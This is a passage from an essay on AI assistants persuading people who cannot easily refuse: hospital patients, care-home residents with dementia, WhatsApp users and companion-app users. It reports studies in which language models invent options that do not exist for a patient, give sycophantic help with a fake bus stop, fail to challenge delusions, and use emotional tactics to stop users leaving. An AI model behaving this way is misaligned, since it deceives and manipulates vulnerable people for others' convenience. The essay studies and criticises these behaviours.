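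The article recommends telling patients explicitly that they can refuse without disadvantage beyond the effects of going untreated. For Hannah, those effects may include a longer stay. An honest message would explain how her illness affects the decision about her release, and add that nobody will punish her for the refusal itself. She may not believe the message, but she could show it to her lawyer.

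### A physiotherapy robot that existed only as text

In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to Dorothy's by asking ChatGPT-3.5 to act as a robot that collects a patient for physiotherapy. The fictional patient always gave the same four replies: he was not in the mood, he was still not up for it, his knee hurt, and finally he felt as if he had the flu. The researchers generated 14 dialogues and varied the prompts. Some prompts gave the model an assertive or expressive personality, some included the time of day or a summary of the benefits of physiotherapy, and some included the patient's age (85) and former job (administrative assistant).

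The model mostly sympathised and talked about the benefits of treatment. It stopped pushing in all 14 dialogues once the patient mentioned flu, but knee pain stopped it less often. In 11 dialogues it suggested adjusting the session, although nobody had told it that an adjusted session was available or suitable. For a captive patient this is a more serious fault than excessive enthusiasm, because he may get out of bed for a session that doesn't exist.

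In the second part of the study, 27 people in Switzerland read five of the dialogues and rated every message, including how far they agreed that the robot would have convinced them in the patient's place. Messages that seemed more assertive also seemed much more persuasive. On a standardised scale, a rise of one unit in perceived assertiveness went with a rise of about 0.74 in persuasiveness, compared with 0.18 for expressiveness. Giving the model a personality had an indirect effect of 0.29 on persuasiveness, and giving it the patient's age and former job had one of 0.12. The time of day and the summary of benefits made no significant difference.

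If the result for personal data is real, it is a little worrying. The data increased persuasiveness only indirectly, by making the robot seem more assertive and expressive rather than by giving the patient better reasons. The raters did not know the patient's age, and the only dialogue they read that used his personal data was also the only one of the 14 with no argument about the benefits of physiotherapy.

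But the result is weak evidence. The raters saw only one dialogue with personal data, so they may have been responding to its particular wording. The researchers later generated each of the five dialogues 100 times and found that the vocabulary was fairly similar, but this does not show that the new versions were equally persuasive. One item on the assertiveness scale was whether a message was "motivating", which is close to whether it was persuasive. The raters were 36 years old on average, nearly all had good memories of physiotherapy, and none was in hospital. The model was already old when the study appeared, and current models would probably produce better arguments.

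Physiotherapists and caregivers in the study also thought that a robot should try to persuade an elderly patient three times and then give up, or stop sooner if going could physically harm the patient. This is a useful rule of thumb, and three attempts in one conversation may be reasonable when someone is just grumpy in the morning. But someone still has to decide when the count restarts, because if it resets at midnight, Dorothy could hear about the programme 84 times in four weeks.

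### Letting patients choose how the system talks

Patients might have more control if they could decide how much persuasion they wanted. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose that patients choose among four styles that Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described in 1992. A *paternalistic* doctor decides what is best and steers the patient towards it. An *informative* doctor supplies facts and leaves the choice to her. An *interpretive* doctor helps her work out what she values. A *deliberative* doctor also argues, as a friend might, that some of those values deserve more weight.

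Zohny and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a dialogue in each style about a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. The paternalistic doctor told her to have a mastectomy. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most in her life and learned about her children, her job and her recent divorce. The deliberative doctor ended up booking a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a little surrounding tissue. The dialogues show that GPT-4 can imitate the styles, but it also wrote the patient's lines, and no real patient took part. They also suggest that the style a patient picks may affect which treatment she gets, even if she thinks she is choosing only a tone of voice.

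The proposal would let Dorothy give actual permission, which the hospital cannot get from its usage figures. If she chose the deliberative style, the assistant could argue for the programme because she had asked it to. If she chose the informative style, it would have to stop making recommendations and answer her questions. She should be able to change her mind at any time, and the hospital should not start everyone on the paternalistic setting and leave them to find out how to change it.

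Zohny and colleagues worry that patients will choose whatever confirms their habits. Someone who dislikes advice might pick the informative style and never hear that she has misunderstood her illness. Patients now get whichever doctor is on duty, so they encounter several styles by chance. That element of chance is not worth preserving for its own sake, but an assistant in any style should correct a factual mistake. A model instructed to persuade might also select the studies that favour one treatment. Zohny and colleagues suggest asking another model to check for manipulation, but this would help less if the hospital had chosen and instructed both models.

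Illness can also take away the abilities a patient needs to choose a style. During a manic episode, Hannah might choose whichever doctor agrees with her. Staff could ask her, while she is well, which style she would want in a crisis, and let her name a friend who can question the setting later.

### Patients for whom a chatbot does not work

Some patients can't use any of the four styles. Kraaijeveld, van Heijster and colleagues worked on an assistant for people who need long-term care, including people with cognitive impairments, which they discuss in *Should virtual assistants be used to help people in vulnerable positions access care?* (2025). The team designed it with potential users, and it adapts how it interacts to different people. They see advantages in a tool that is always available and can suit people whom ordinary health services serve badly.

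Kraaijeveld and colleagues also doubt whether an assistant should replace human contact, particularly for complicated requests, and warn that it may be unclear who is responsible when it causes harm. Their most useful warning is that when most users are happy with an assistant, their satisfaction can hide the few who cannot read well, speak clearly or find the right button. The streetcar company had a similar figure when it reported that 92 per cent of passengers wanted the radio. The researchers therefore want a human to remain easy to reach for everyone. On Dorothy's ward, that would mean a call button that brings a nurse without going through the assistant.

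## People with dementia and AI companions

A call button doesn't help someone who has forgotten what it is for. Suppose Irene, who is eighty-four and has Alzheimer's disease, lives in a care home that has put an AI companion on her bedside table. It looks like an old telephone, has no screen, and chats with her in a warm voice. Similar devices exist. In November 2026 a company called Amical was offering to lend its screen-free companion phones to British researchers, according to Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026).

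Most afternoons at about five, Irene asks the device when her husband, Frank, will be home. Frank died six years ago. The device could tell her that, change the subject, respond to the feeling behind the question, or say that he will be back after tea.

### Four replies about Frank

Much of the British debate starts from an inquiry that the Mental Health Foundation, a charity, began in 2014. Its 21-member panel included two people with dementia. As Kirtley and Williamson (2016) report in *What is Truth?*, the panel put carers' replies on a scale from telling the whole truth to lying. The steps in between are, in order, looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting them, and going along with them. The panel said carers should start as near to the whole truth as they can and move along the scale only if the truth would cause unnecessary distress. It accepted outright lies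 only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm.

The usual objection to telling Irene the truth is that every afternoon she will hear of Frank's death as if for the first time. Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, calls this "the ubiquitous case" because people so often use it to justify lying. In 25 years of dementia practice, he could not recall staff having to keep up such a lie for long. He remembered a man who became violent while his family hid his wife's death from him, and who calmed down once a member of staff told him. He also remembered a woman whose husband and son had died. She grieved again each time she was told, but she was grateful for the truth. Years later she recalled both deaths unprompted, and was sad but not overwhelmed.

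Hughes picked these cases from memory, so they can't show how often honesty turns out well. In both, people broke the news and could see how the patient took it. Having a device announce a death to a woman alone in her room is riskier. Relatives in Peru interviewed for *Navigating dementia care* commonly found that correcting the person with dementia made things worse. One handled it better when her mother wanted to buy fish at seven in the evening. She walked with her to the stall, and her mother saw that it was closed and was happy to go home.

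The device could distract Irene by playing a song she likes or asking about the garden, which would spare her the grief without telling her anything false. But a question that upsets someone may be about a real problem. *Exploring nursing home resident and their care partner priorities for care* describes a resident trying to explain that his electric wheelchair was broken, while a staff member kept steering the conversation to his daughter's visits. A device that is good at changing the subject could deflect every resident's complaints in this way, and the manager would think the residents were content.

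To respond to the feeling, the device has to treat the question as a sign of what Irene needs. Kirtley and Williamson explain that people with dementia often use old memories to make sense of the present, and that an odd belief can express an unmet need. At five o'clock Irene may be lonely, or may think she ought to be cooking. The device could say, "You're thinking about Frank. What did he like for his tea?" This is probably the best opening of the four, since it is true and lets her talk about him. But she may well answer, "Sausages, but when is he coming?", and then the device has to choose again.

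Staff often tell comforting lies to people with dementia. Hughes cites a survey in which 96 per cent of British nurses and care staff had done so. In another survey, to which only 38 per cent of those approached replied, 69 per cent of psychiatrists in north-east England had lied to a patient who lacked capacity because they thought it was in the patient's *best interests*. This is the standard others use to make decisions for such a person, taking the person's known values into account. Staff lie about much more than bereavement. In *Therapeutic lying*, Brazilian speech and language therapists said they also lied to get people to eat, take their medicine or stay in the building.

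People with dementia don't reject all such lies. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances. These views are hard to reconcile, because "he'll be back after tea" comforts Irene only if it deceives her. Perhaps the participants were really objecting to lies that serve the liar.

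Defenders of lying usually attach conditions. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* reports that staff, psychologists and people with dementia all had reservations, but tended to accept a lie that kept someone safe or reduced distress. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser prefers distraction and small distortions to outright lies, which she would keep as a last resort. In one of the milder cases, a man told his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. Hughes would excuse untruths only in extreme situations, and recalls a lie that spared a man an injection of a psychotropic drug. Irene's situation is far less extreme, because she asks her question on an ordinary afternoon and three other replies are available.

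### A voice that never sounds impatient

For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) observed staff directly instead of relying on surveys, which depend on what staff remember and admit. The lead researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two dementia wards in north-east England, and in 338 hours recorded 250 statements by 63 staff that were not the whole truth. One man asked where his wife was. She was dead, but a nurse kindly promised to let him know as soon as she came across her, and he walked away satisfied. Another nurse, who wanted to finish the medicine round, firmly told a patient that her daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers. The patient let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth and later spat them out.

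Murray and colleagues conclude that a lie is likely to help when the teller is warm and wants to meet the patient's needs, and much less likely to help when it serves the teller's own needs. They judged this mostly by how patients reacted at the time. That is a lenient test, because many of these patients forgot a conversation within minutes and could not complain about it later.

On the ward, the nurse's impatience showed in her voice and her shoulders, and the patient resisted. A synthetic voice can stay warm whatever the care home wants from it. If the home wants the medicine round finished by nine, the device can invent a phone call from Irene's daughter in the same gentle tone it uses to ask about Frank. Irene could then no longer rely on tone of voice, one of the few clues she can still read.

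A device would also turn an occasional lie into a policy. If Irene asks about Frank four times every afternoon, it will answer her 1,460 times a year, and the same software may answer forty other residents. The Mental Health Foundation's panel wanted carers to tailor each reply to the person, keep replies consistent between family and staff, and write down what worked. A device could help with the last two because it can keep a record of its replies. But it would do harm if it told Irene that Frank was on his way an hour after her daughter had taken her to his grave.

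The panel was particularly wary of what it called environmental lies, meaning places built to deceive. The best-known example is a fake bus stop where residents who want to leave can wait for a bus that never comes. A German position paper from 2019 allows such fictions only if they help a particular person, there is no suitable alternative and the main purpose isn't to save staff work. It rejects standardised versions altogether, which would clearly rule out an AI companion that tells every widow in the home that her husband will be back soon.

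Care managers may now ask a chatbot whether a fake bus stop is acceptable. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, Kolb (2026) put five questions about fake bus stops to four language models, five times each. A separate run of one of these models scored every answer on seven points, such as whether it mentioned the deception and suggested honest alternatives first. Average scores ranged from 5.2 to 7 when Kolb asked neutrally what experts thought. They fell to between 0.2 and 4 when he wrote as an experienced ward manager whose team was in favour and who wanted help setting up a fake bus stop.

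Kolb interprets this as *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is probably part of the explanation, but the last question was also about how to build a bus stop, while the others were about its merits. When a worried nurse asked whether to introduce a bus stop, three of the four models scored almost as well as before. The result still matters for Irene, because the people who configure her device are more likely to ask how to do something than whether to do it.

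### An off switch she may not look for

Irene's device has an off switch underneath. To use it, she has to know it is there and that the voice comes from a machine. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia using social robots, and found that participants often changed their view of what the robot was. In one home, most residents understood that a robotic cat wasn't real, but staff noticed that residents often changed their minds when it moved. Another participant saw a similar cat as a robot on some days and as a live animal on others. Someone who mistakes the voice for a visitor's will not look for a switch, and may think it rude to put the phone down.

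Irene may also forget that she has refused. If she tells the device at ten o'clock to stop talking about the exercise class and greets it warmly at eleven, she hasn't changed her mind about the class. Bhagwat's suggestion that refusals should expire so that people can reconsider doesn't suit her, because the device would then repeat a question she has already answered. The device should drop the subject until she raises it herself or someone she trusts asks her again.

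Irene's abilities also change from hour to hour. In *Experiencing dementia*, people with the condition and their relatives said that the ability to communicate varied within a day and between days. Several found talking on the phone harder than face to face, which should concern anyone designing a voice-only companion. English law allows for this variation, because the Mental Capacity Act 2005 ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time. Nobody can assess Irene's capacity before each of thirty conversations a day, but the device could at least leave anything important until the morning, and until a person is there.

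When people cannot give informed consent, carers and researchers often look for *assent*, a willingness to go along with something, and treat visible distress as a refusal. Under the Mental Capacity Act, with narrow exceptions, researchers may not do anything to a participant who lacks capacity if she appears to object, by resisting or otherwise. They must also withdraw her without delay if she indicates in any way that she wants to stop. By that standard, Irene refuses the device whenever she pushes it away, cries while it is talking or shuts it in a drawer.

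This is a good rule for deciding when to stop but a poor one for deciding whether to carry on, because a resident who is apathetic, or who has spent her life doing as doctors told her, may show no reaction. Taking a robot away can also cause distress. Wang and colleagues mention a woman who screamed and searched for a robotic dog when staff removed it to clean it and change its battery. Her distress shows that she was attached to the dog, but not that it was good for her. None of the 26 studies reported explaining to participants afterwards what the robot had been.

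### Which Irene should decide?

When Irene was well, she was a strict vegetarian and told her daughter she would rather hear bad news than be humoured. Now she reaches for the sausages and calms down when someone says Frank is on his way. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier or current preferences should guide the people who care for her.

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) for honouring the wishes a person held before developing dementia. He distinguished *experiential interests*, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, which are interests in living the kind of life one believes to be good. He thought that a person with advanced dementia can no longer form views about her life as a whole, but that she still has critical interests, which others can honour or betray. His example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease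 whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He concluded that doctors should respect it, even if she was now happy.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this would sacrifice a contented woman to the opinions of someone who did not know what her illness would be like. People who write such documents often know little about dementia, and they can't revise them once they learn more. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about whether their lives form a coherent story. She thought carers should put the patient's current interests first, such as comfort, pleasure and company.

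Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) argued that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still *value* things. She rejected the assumption, shared by both positions, that a person who has lost track of her life story has only passing desires. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect may depend on living up to it. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, who dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler" but took pride in helping a researcher with what he called the project. The value was his own, even though he needed other people to work out how to act on it.

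The Mental Capacity Act doesn't settle the dispute. It requires people making a best-interests decision to consider the person's past and present wishes, along with her beliefs and values, but doesn't rank them. Their ranking matters when a device tries to influence Irene.

| The device wants Irene to | Earlier values (Dworkin) | Present interests (Dresser) | Remaining capacity to value (Jaworska) |
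|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | Suggest vegetarian dishes | Suggest whatever she enjoys and can safely swallow | Find out whether eating meat still troubles her |
| Take her medicine | Follow the treatment she wanted, with the honesty she asked for | Press for a painkiller, but hardly at all for a tablet whose benefit she may never feel | Find out whether she dislikes the taste or dislikes being ordered about |
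| Stop asking to go home | Ask what home meant to her, and where she had chosen to live | Relieve whatever is upsetting her now | Look for something she still cares about, such as being needed |

Whether a persuasive reply is honest can depend on who says it. In *Description of Process and Content of Online Dementia Coaching for Family Caregivers*, a man says his wife always tells him she isn't hungry. The coach suggests he answer, "I know you're not hungry, but I would love your company while I eat." This is good persuasion because it accepts her answer and gives her a true reason to come to the table. Irene's device couldn't honestly say the same, because it doesn't eat and wouldn't miss her. It could truthfully tell her that her friend Joan is already sitting down.

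On Dworkin's view, Irene's trust in doctors would count in favour of giving her the tablets, but her dislike of being humoured would count against disguising them. A nurse on the wards in north-east England gave a patient paracetamol as "a little drink", and the patient accepted it happily. Dresser could approve of this if the drug eased real pain. Jaworska would first want to know why the patient might refuse. If she dislikes the taste, staff can openly offer another form of the drug. If she dislikes having decisions made for her, asking whether she would like it before or after her tea respects something she still cares about.

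The request to go home deserves the most caution, because the care home benefits directly if Irene stops making it. She may want her old house, but she may also need the toilet, be cold, or believe that her children are due back from school. None of the three philosophers gives any weight to the quiet the home would gain. Her request may also matter legally. In England and Wales, a resident's objections can lead her representative to ask a court whether the home may keep her there. If the device gently talked Irene out of asking, it would remove the evidence that she objects. It should instead pass each request on to a person, with the time and her own words.

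For everyday matters like these, Jaworska's approach seems the most useful, because someone who knows Irene can try to answer the questions it raises. It becomes less useful as the illness advances and she shows fewer signs of valuing anything. Decisions then have to rest mostly on Dresser's concern for comfort. Dworkin's view is strongest where the earlier Irene spoke about the specific issue, as she did about being humoured. Her daughter could tell the staff what Irene said, and they could set the device never to say that Frank is coming.

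### Does companionship depend on deception?

Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006) made the best-known case against robot companions in *In the Hands of Machines?*. They argued that a robot can't care about anyone, so an old person who feels loved by one is mistaken, and the robot comforts her only because of that mistake. People want to have friends, not just to believe they have them, so the deception leaves her worse off even if she feels better. The Sparrows thought it wrong to deliberately deceive people in this way, and they also expected robots to reduce the time older people spent with human beings.

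One reply is that these robots need not deceive anyone. Under Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's definition, a robot deceives only if its design leads someone to believe that it is a real person or animal. Many users seem to know that it isn't, at least some of the time. One man told a robotic seal that he loved it, then said he was scratching its tummy and could feel the batteries. Others with mild dementia chose to treat the seal as real while knowing that it was a robot. That looks more like play than delusion, and adults who cry at films do something similar.

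This works for those users but not for the woman who believed the cat was her own. The robotics researchers Noel and Amanda Sharkey argue that we should focus on the person who forms the false belief, whether or not anyone meant to deceive her. Wang and colleagues also conclude that existing studies can't establish which features of a robot cause such beliefs, so designers who want to prevent these beliefs have little evidence to guide them.

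Another reply is that the benefits need not come from feeling loved. Portacolone and Feddoes (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Play a Role in Cultivating Social Connections*, mention Juanita Erickson, a 93-year-old who asked her companion robot for jokes to tell her friends downstairs. Nobody deceived her, and the robot gave her more contact with people. But Portacolone and Feddoes share the Sparrows' worry that robots will replace human company. New York officials gave companion robots to 800 older residents in 2022. Portacolone and Feddoes would rather see technology that brings people together in the same room.

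The Sparrows' objection is most convincing when someone uses the false belief to get something. In one of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, staff got people out of bed by telling them that the robotic cat was waiting for them. A resident who merely enjoys a purring toy loses little by being wrong about it. These residents may have been glad to be up, but anyone who got up for the cat's sake was acting on a need that didn't exist. Irene's device would use a false belief in the same way if it told her that it would be sad unless she finished her soup.

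### What the trials have found

Evidence about companions built on language models is still limited. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies of conversational systems for people with dementia or milder impairment and their carers. Eight of the studies used language models or other generative AI. None of the eight compared the system with usual care in a large enough randomised trial.

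In one of the eight studies, adding GPT-3.5 to a companion for long-term care residents raised the average session from under three minutes to almost 54, and six of the ten participants asked for more. Good conversation could explain the longer sessions, but so could a talkative machine and a polite listener who didn't know how to end the call. Chan and colleagues rightly warn that longer conversations are not evidence of improved health. In a second study, eight people with early dementia used MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, for about a month. They enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and stressed that it could not replace people, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*.

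Evidence from longer use is no clearer so far. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 with mild impairment or late-onset psychosis kept a talking robot at home for 18 months. Psychological scales showed no consistent improvement, though four of the five wanted to keep the robot. In *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion?*, the neurologist Joe Verghese told The New York Times that some carers had seen an AI companion lift a patient's mood. He doubted that it improved thinking, but thought better mood was worthwhile in itself. That seems right, and better mood may be the only benefit that matters for Irene.

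Older robots, most of which could not hold much of a conversation, were tested in larger trials. In a South Korean trial with 66 people, a programme using a robot called PIO raised scores on a 30-point test of thinking by an average of 3.9 points, while the comparison group's scores changed little. The programme had no significant effect on depression. In a French trial with 52 people, memory training from a robot did no better than usual care. All the randomised trials in the review had at least some risk of bias.

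In the most revealing trial, which had 103 participants, researchers gave residents of Hong Kong nursing homes a childlike robot called Kabochan and later took it away. After 16 weeks, carers reported less distress over the residents' symptoms. At week 24, after the robot had been removed, the residents who had used it had more severe symptoms. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot had been helping. It also suggests that a home can harm people by ending a contract, much as prisons did when they changed tablet suppliers. These residents could not have understood where the robot went.

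The trials measured memory, mood, carers' wellbeing and ease of use, so they provide very little evidence about how easily a companion could talk someone into something. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School wants regulators to require trials of the products companies actually sell to older people, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*. Such trials should count how often users give in after saying no, if the product reminds them to eat and take their tablets.

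### When the device believes her too

One evening Irene can't find her purse and tells her AI companion that Grace, a night carer, has stolen it. A companion trained to be agreeable may answer that this must be awful and that she is right to be careful. By bedtime Irene is afraid of Grace, who helps her to the toilet.

Language models are prone to this because developers reward them for answers that people like, as the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor explained in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Some psychiatrists worry about a feedback loop in which the user states a belief, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models on simulated conversations with users who were becoming delusional, and all of them failed to some extent to challenge the delusions. The study also discusses real patients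 who had used chatbots heavily while developing psychosis or mania, but it is hard to tell whether the chatbots made them ill or they used chatbots more because they were becoming ill.

These studies mostly concern psychosis, and Irene differs from people with psychosis in ways that could make her risk higher or lower. She may forget the accusation by morning, which would break the loop. But a device that remembers the accusation could restart the loop by asking whether she found her purse. False beliefs are also very common in dementia. Kirtley and Williamson estimate that around half of people with dementia in the UK may at any time be living with a different reality from the people around them.

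Care guidance makes the problem harder because it often recommends going along with a mistaken belief. When a patient on one of the English wards announced that her friend, a barrister, was coming from Leeds, a healthcare assistant said they would make him a cup of tea. This kept the frightened woman calm, but agreeing with Irene about Grace would frighten Irene more and could lead to Grace losing her job. Before a device plays along with a belief, it therefore needs to take into account what the belief will make the person feel and do, and who is being accused.

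The device also can't assume that Irene is wrong. Kirtley and Williamson warn carers not to treat an unusual claim as false just because the speaker has dementia, and care workers do sometimes steal. The device can't find out whether Irene is right, so it should neither agree nor argue. It could say, "It's upsetting to lose your purse. I'll ask someone to come and help you look." Then it should call a member of staff other than Grace, and record the accusation where the manager and Irene's daughter will see it.

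## Assistants built into phones and messaging apps

Irene's daughter can ask the care home to take the companion away if it frightens Irene, but she has no such option with the assistant in her own messaging app. In March 2025 Meta began adding its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other European countries "without any prior request from users" (Italian Competition Authority, 2025).

WhatsApp users can look things up wherever they like, and they aren't confined like hospital patients or prisoners. But many of them need the app for other reasons, so it is less obvious how they could avoid the assistant built into it.

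### A button that stays on the screen

Meta put a colourful circle on WhatsApp's main screen that opened a chat with its assistant, and added the words "Ask Meta AI" to the search bar. People could also call the assistant into group chats. In its full decision opening the case in July 2025, Italy's competition regulator noted that users did not appear able to remove either the circle or the search feature (Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato, 2025). WhatsApp had told the BBC that spring that the assistant was entirely optional, which was true in the sense that nobody had to use it. People who preferred ChatGPT could add it as a contact, but doing so did not remove Meta's circle.

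The assistant was then added to more parts of the app. By a second decision in December, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (2025) had found another "Ask" button in the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option that appeared when someone forwarded a message.

Users also had trouble finding out what happened to their questions. The assistant's first message said that Meta did not use their chats to improve its AI, but Meta's privacy pages said that it did and offered a form for objecting. Meta later told the regulator that it was not training its model on Italian users' WhatsApp conversations "at the moment".

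Apple gave its users more control. When Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into newer iPhones, arrived in October 2024, it was off until the owner turned it on. Three months later Apple began turning it on by default, but owners could still switch it off in the settings. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were more like WhatsApp's button, because users could not turn them off when they launched in the United States in May 2024. Users could, however, click a "Web" filter after each search to see only links. A summary is also harder to ignore than a button, because people read it before they reach the sources.

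### What the competition cases have decided

The Italian case began with the button for Meta's assistant in WhatsApp. The Italian authority suspected that Meta was using WhatsApp's popularity to win users for the assistant without having to make a better one. Regulators call it *tying* when a company that dominates one market attaches a second product to the first, so that customers get both.

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the software that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, banning companies whose main product there was an AI assistant. A restaurant could still use a chatbot to take orders, but ChatGPT and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had to leave by 15 January 2026. Meta said that general-purpose chatbots strained a system designed for other uses, and that the change affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts in the EU.

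The Italian Competition Authority proposed two temporary measures in November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. One would suspend the new terms, and the other would stop Meta from making its own assistant more prominent in WhatsApp. Meta objected that the second measure was vague and would stifle innovation. In December, the authority ordered the terms suspended, according to the authority's *Meta AI* (2025).

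The European Commission opened its own case about the ban, at first for every country in the European Economic Area except Italy. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which Ribera called too high for them to sustain (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). In May Meta offered them a free month (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission was not satisfied, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

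Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that ordinary European businesses paid for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI but a weaker one about Luzia, whose maker has no other large service for reaching people. The Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified the ban, according to its full reasoning, published in October (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

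Italy closed its case without a final ruling. The Commission had extended its investigation to Italian territory in April, which ended the Italian authority's power to act, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* explains.

Ribera said the order preserved people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them", but it does so only for people who want an assistant. None of these orders requires Meta to let users remove the button, and neither authority has decided whether Meta was allowed to install it without asking. The Commission's main investigation was still open when it published its reasoning.

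### Adding up the cost of leaving

Marta, an electrician in Bologna, finds Meta AI irritating and is thinking about giving up WhatsApp. Her first problem is that everyone she knows uses it. About 90 per cent of Italians use WhatsApp every month, compared with 47 per cent for Telegram. The only other app with a similar reach is Messenger, which also belongs to Meta and contains Meta AI.

The gap matters more for groups. Suppose Marta wants to move a chat with five friends who each choose their apps independently. The chance that all five already use WhatsApp is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. For Telegram it is 0.472⁵, or about 2 per cent. Friends tend to use the same apps, so the real gap is probably smaller, but one person who refuses to install Telegram is enough to stop the whole group from moving there.

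Work and school also make WhatsApp hard to leave. Marta's customers send her photographs of their fuse boxes there, and her daughter's teacher uses it to announce school trips. If Marta leaves, she loses jobs and her daughter misses the trip to Ravenna. Employees can be in a similar position when their employer chooses software with a built-in assistant, such as Microsoft's office programs.

The assistant is also built into features she uses for other things. When she searches her messages for a customer's address, the search bar prompts her to ask Meta AI instead. OpenAI complained to the Italian regulator that only Meta's assistant could join group chats, so people who wanted to settle an argument among friends would naturally use that one.

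If Marta starts using the assistant, its memory will gradually become another reason to stay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that people can easily switch between assistants until one "starts getting to know you". Luzia's maker told the regulator that it could not transfer what its assistant had learned on WhatsApp to its own app, and that users who moved would therefore get a worse service.

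Finally, people tend to stay with the service they already use. In 2024 Luzia's maker tried to move its WhatsApp users to a separate app, and its total monthly users fell by 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI said that almost everyone who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp used it only there, and that very few downloaded its app when it encouraged them to. Both companies wanted the regulator to act, so they had a reason to stress these figures. Still, downloading the ChatGPT app is free and takes about a minute, which suggests that even a very small effort deters many people from switching.

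### Is anyone captive here?

Meta answers that WhatsApp "is just an app on a phone". It told the Italian regulator that switching between chatbots costs people little or nothing and that many use several. Italians were downloading the ChatGPT app 981,000 times a month, and Google's Gemini was already on every Android phone. Only 500,000 to 1 million of Italy's roughly 37 million WhatsApp users, less than 3 per cent, used Meta AI in the app each day in November 2025, and Meta said that use was falling. Marta can go for years without using Meta AI, unlike Dorothy, who has to use her hospital's assistant to get breakfast.

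This argument is strong and probably right about Marta, for whom the button is a nuisance. She can't easily leave WhatsApp, but she can avoid being persuaded without leaving it, provided that the assistant responds only when she messages it.

The opposing argument starts from people who have less choice than Marta, such as her seventy-nine-year-old father, Gino. She set up WhatsApp on his phone so that he could see photographs of his granddaughter, and he has never installed an app himself. When he wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets, he asks the circle. In an internal document from June 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT on WhatsApp as a way to reach people like him, "marginalized users" who would probably never use its own app. When Meta banned the other assistants, it removed the only alternatives that many of these people were likely to use. Gino could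 in theory get the same information elsewhere, but he would need skills he doesn't have.

Meta can also change the assistant after people have come to depend on the app around it. Justice Douglas had a similar worry in 1952 about streetcar loudspeakers that played harmless music. Meta doesn't have to make Meta AI wait until someone taps it. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots on its platforms to message people first. Meta said such a bot would follow up only if the person had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and would stop if the first follow-up got no reply. Treating silence as a refusal is a good rule, and better than the one Dorothy's hospital follows at breakfast, but Meta set the rule itself and can drop it.

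So whether someone is captive depends much more on the person than on the app. Someone who already uses another assistant, or none, is free in the way Meta describes. People like Gino, who can manage only the built-in assistant, are captive to a degree, as are employees who have to use an assistant at work. Marta is somewhere in between. If the assistant started writing to her unprompted, she would move closer to her father's position, because she could avoid its messages only by giving up her customers.

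### Apps that don't want to say goodbye

People who have become fond of a chatbot face a different problem. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user, chat for a while and then say goodbye, and collected 1,200 farewells from six popular apps.

On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The chatbots used six tactics. Some replies said that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot had just taken, or suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer a question, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user's wrist. The sixth app, the wellbeing app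 Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companies can evidently build a companion app without them.

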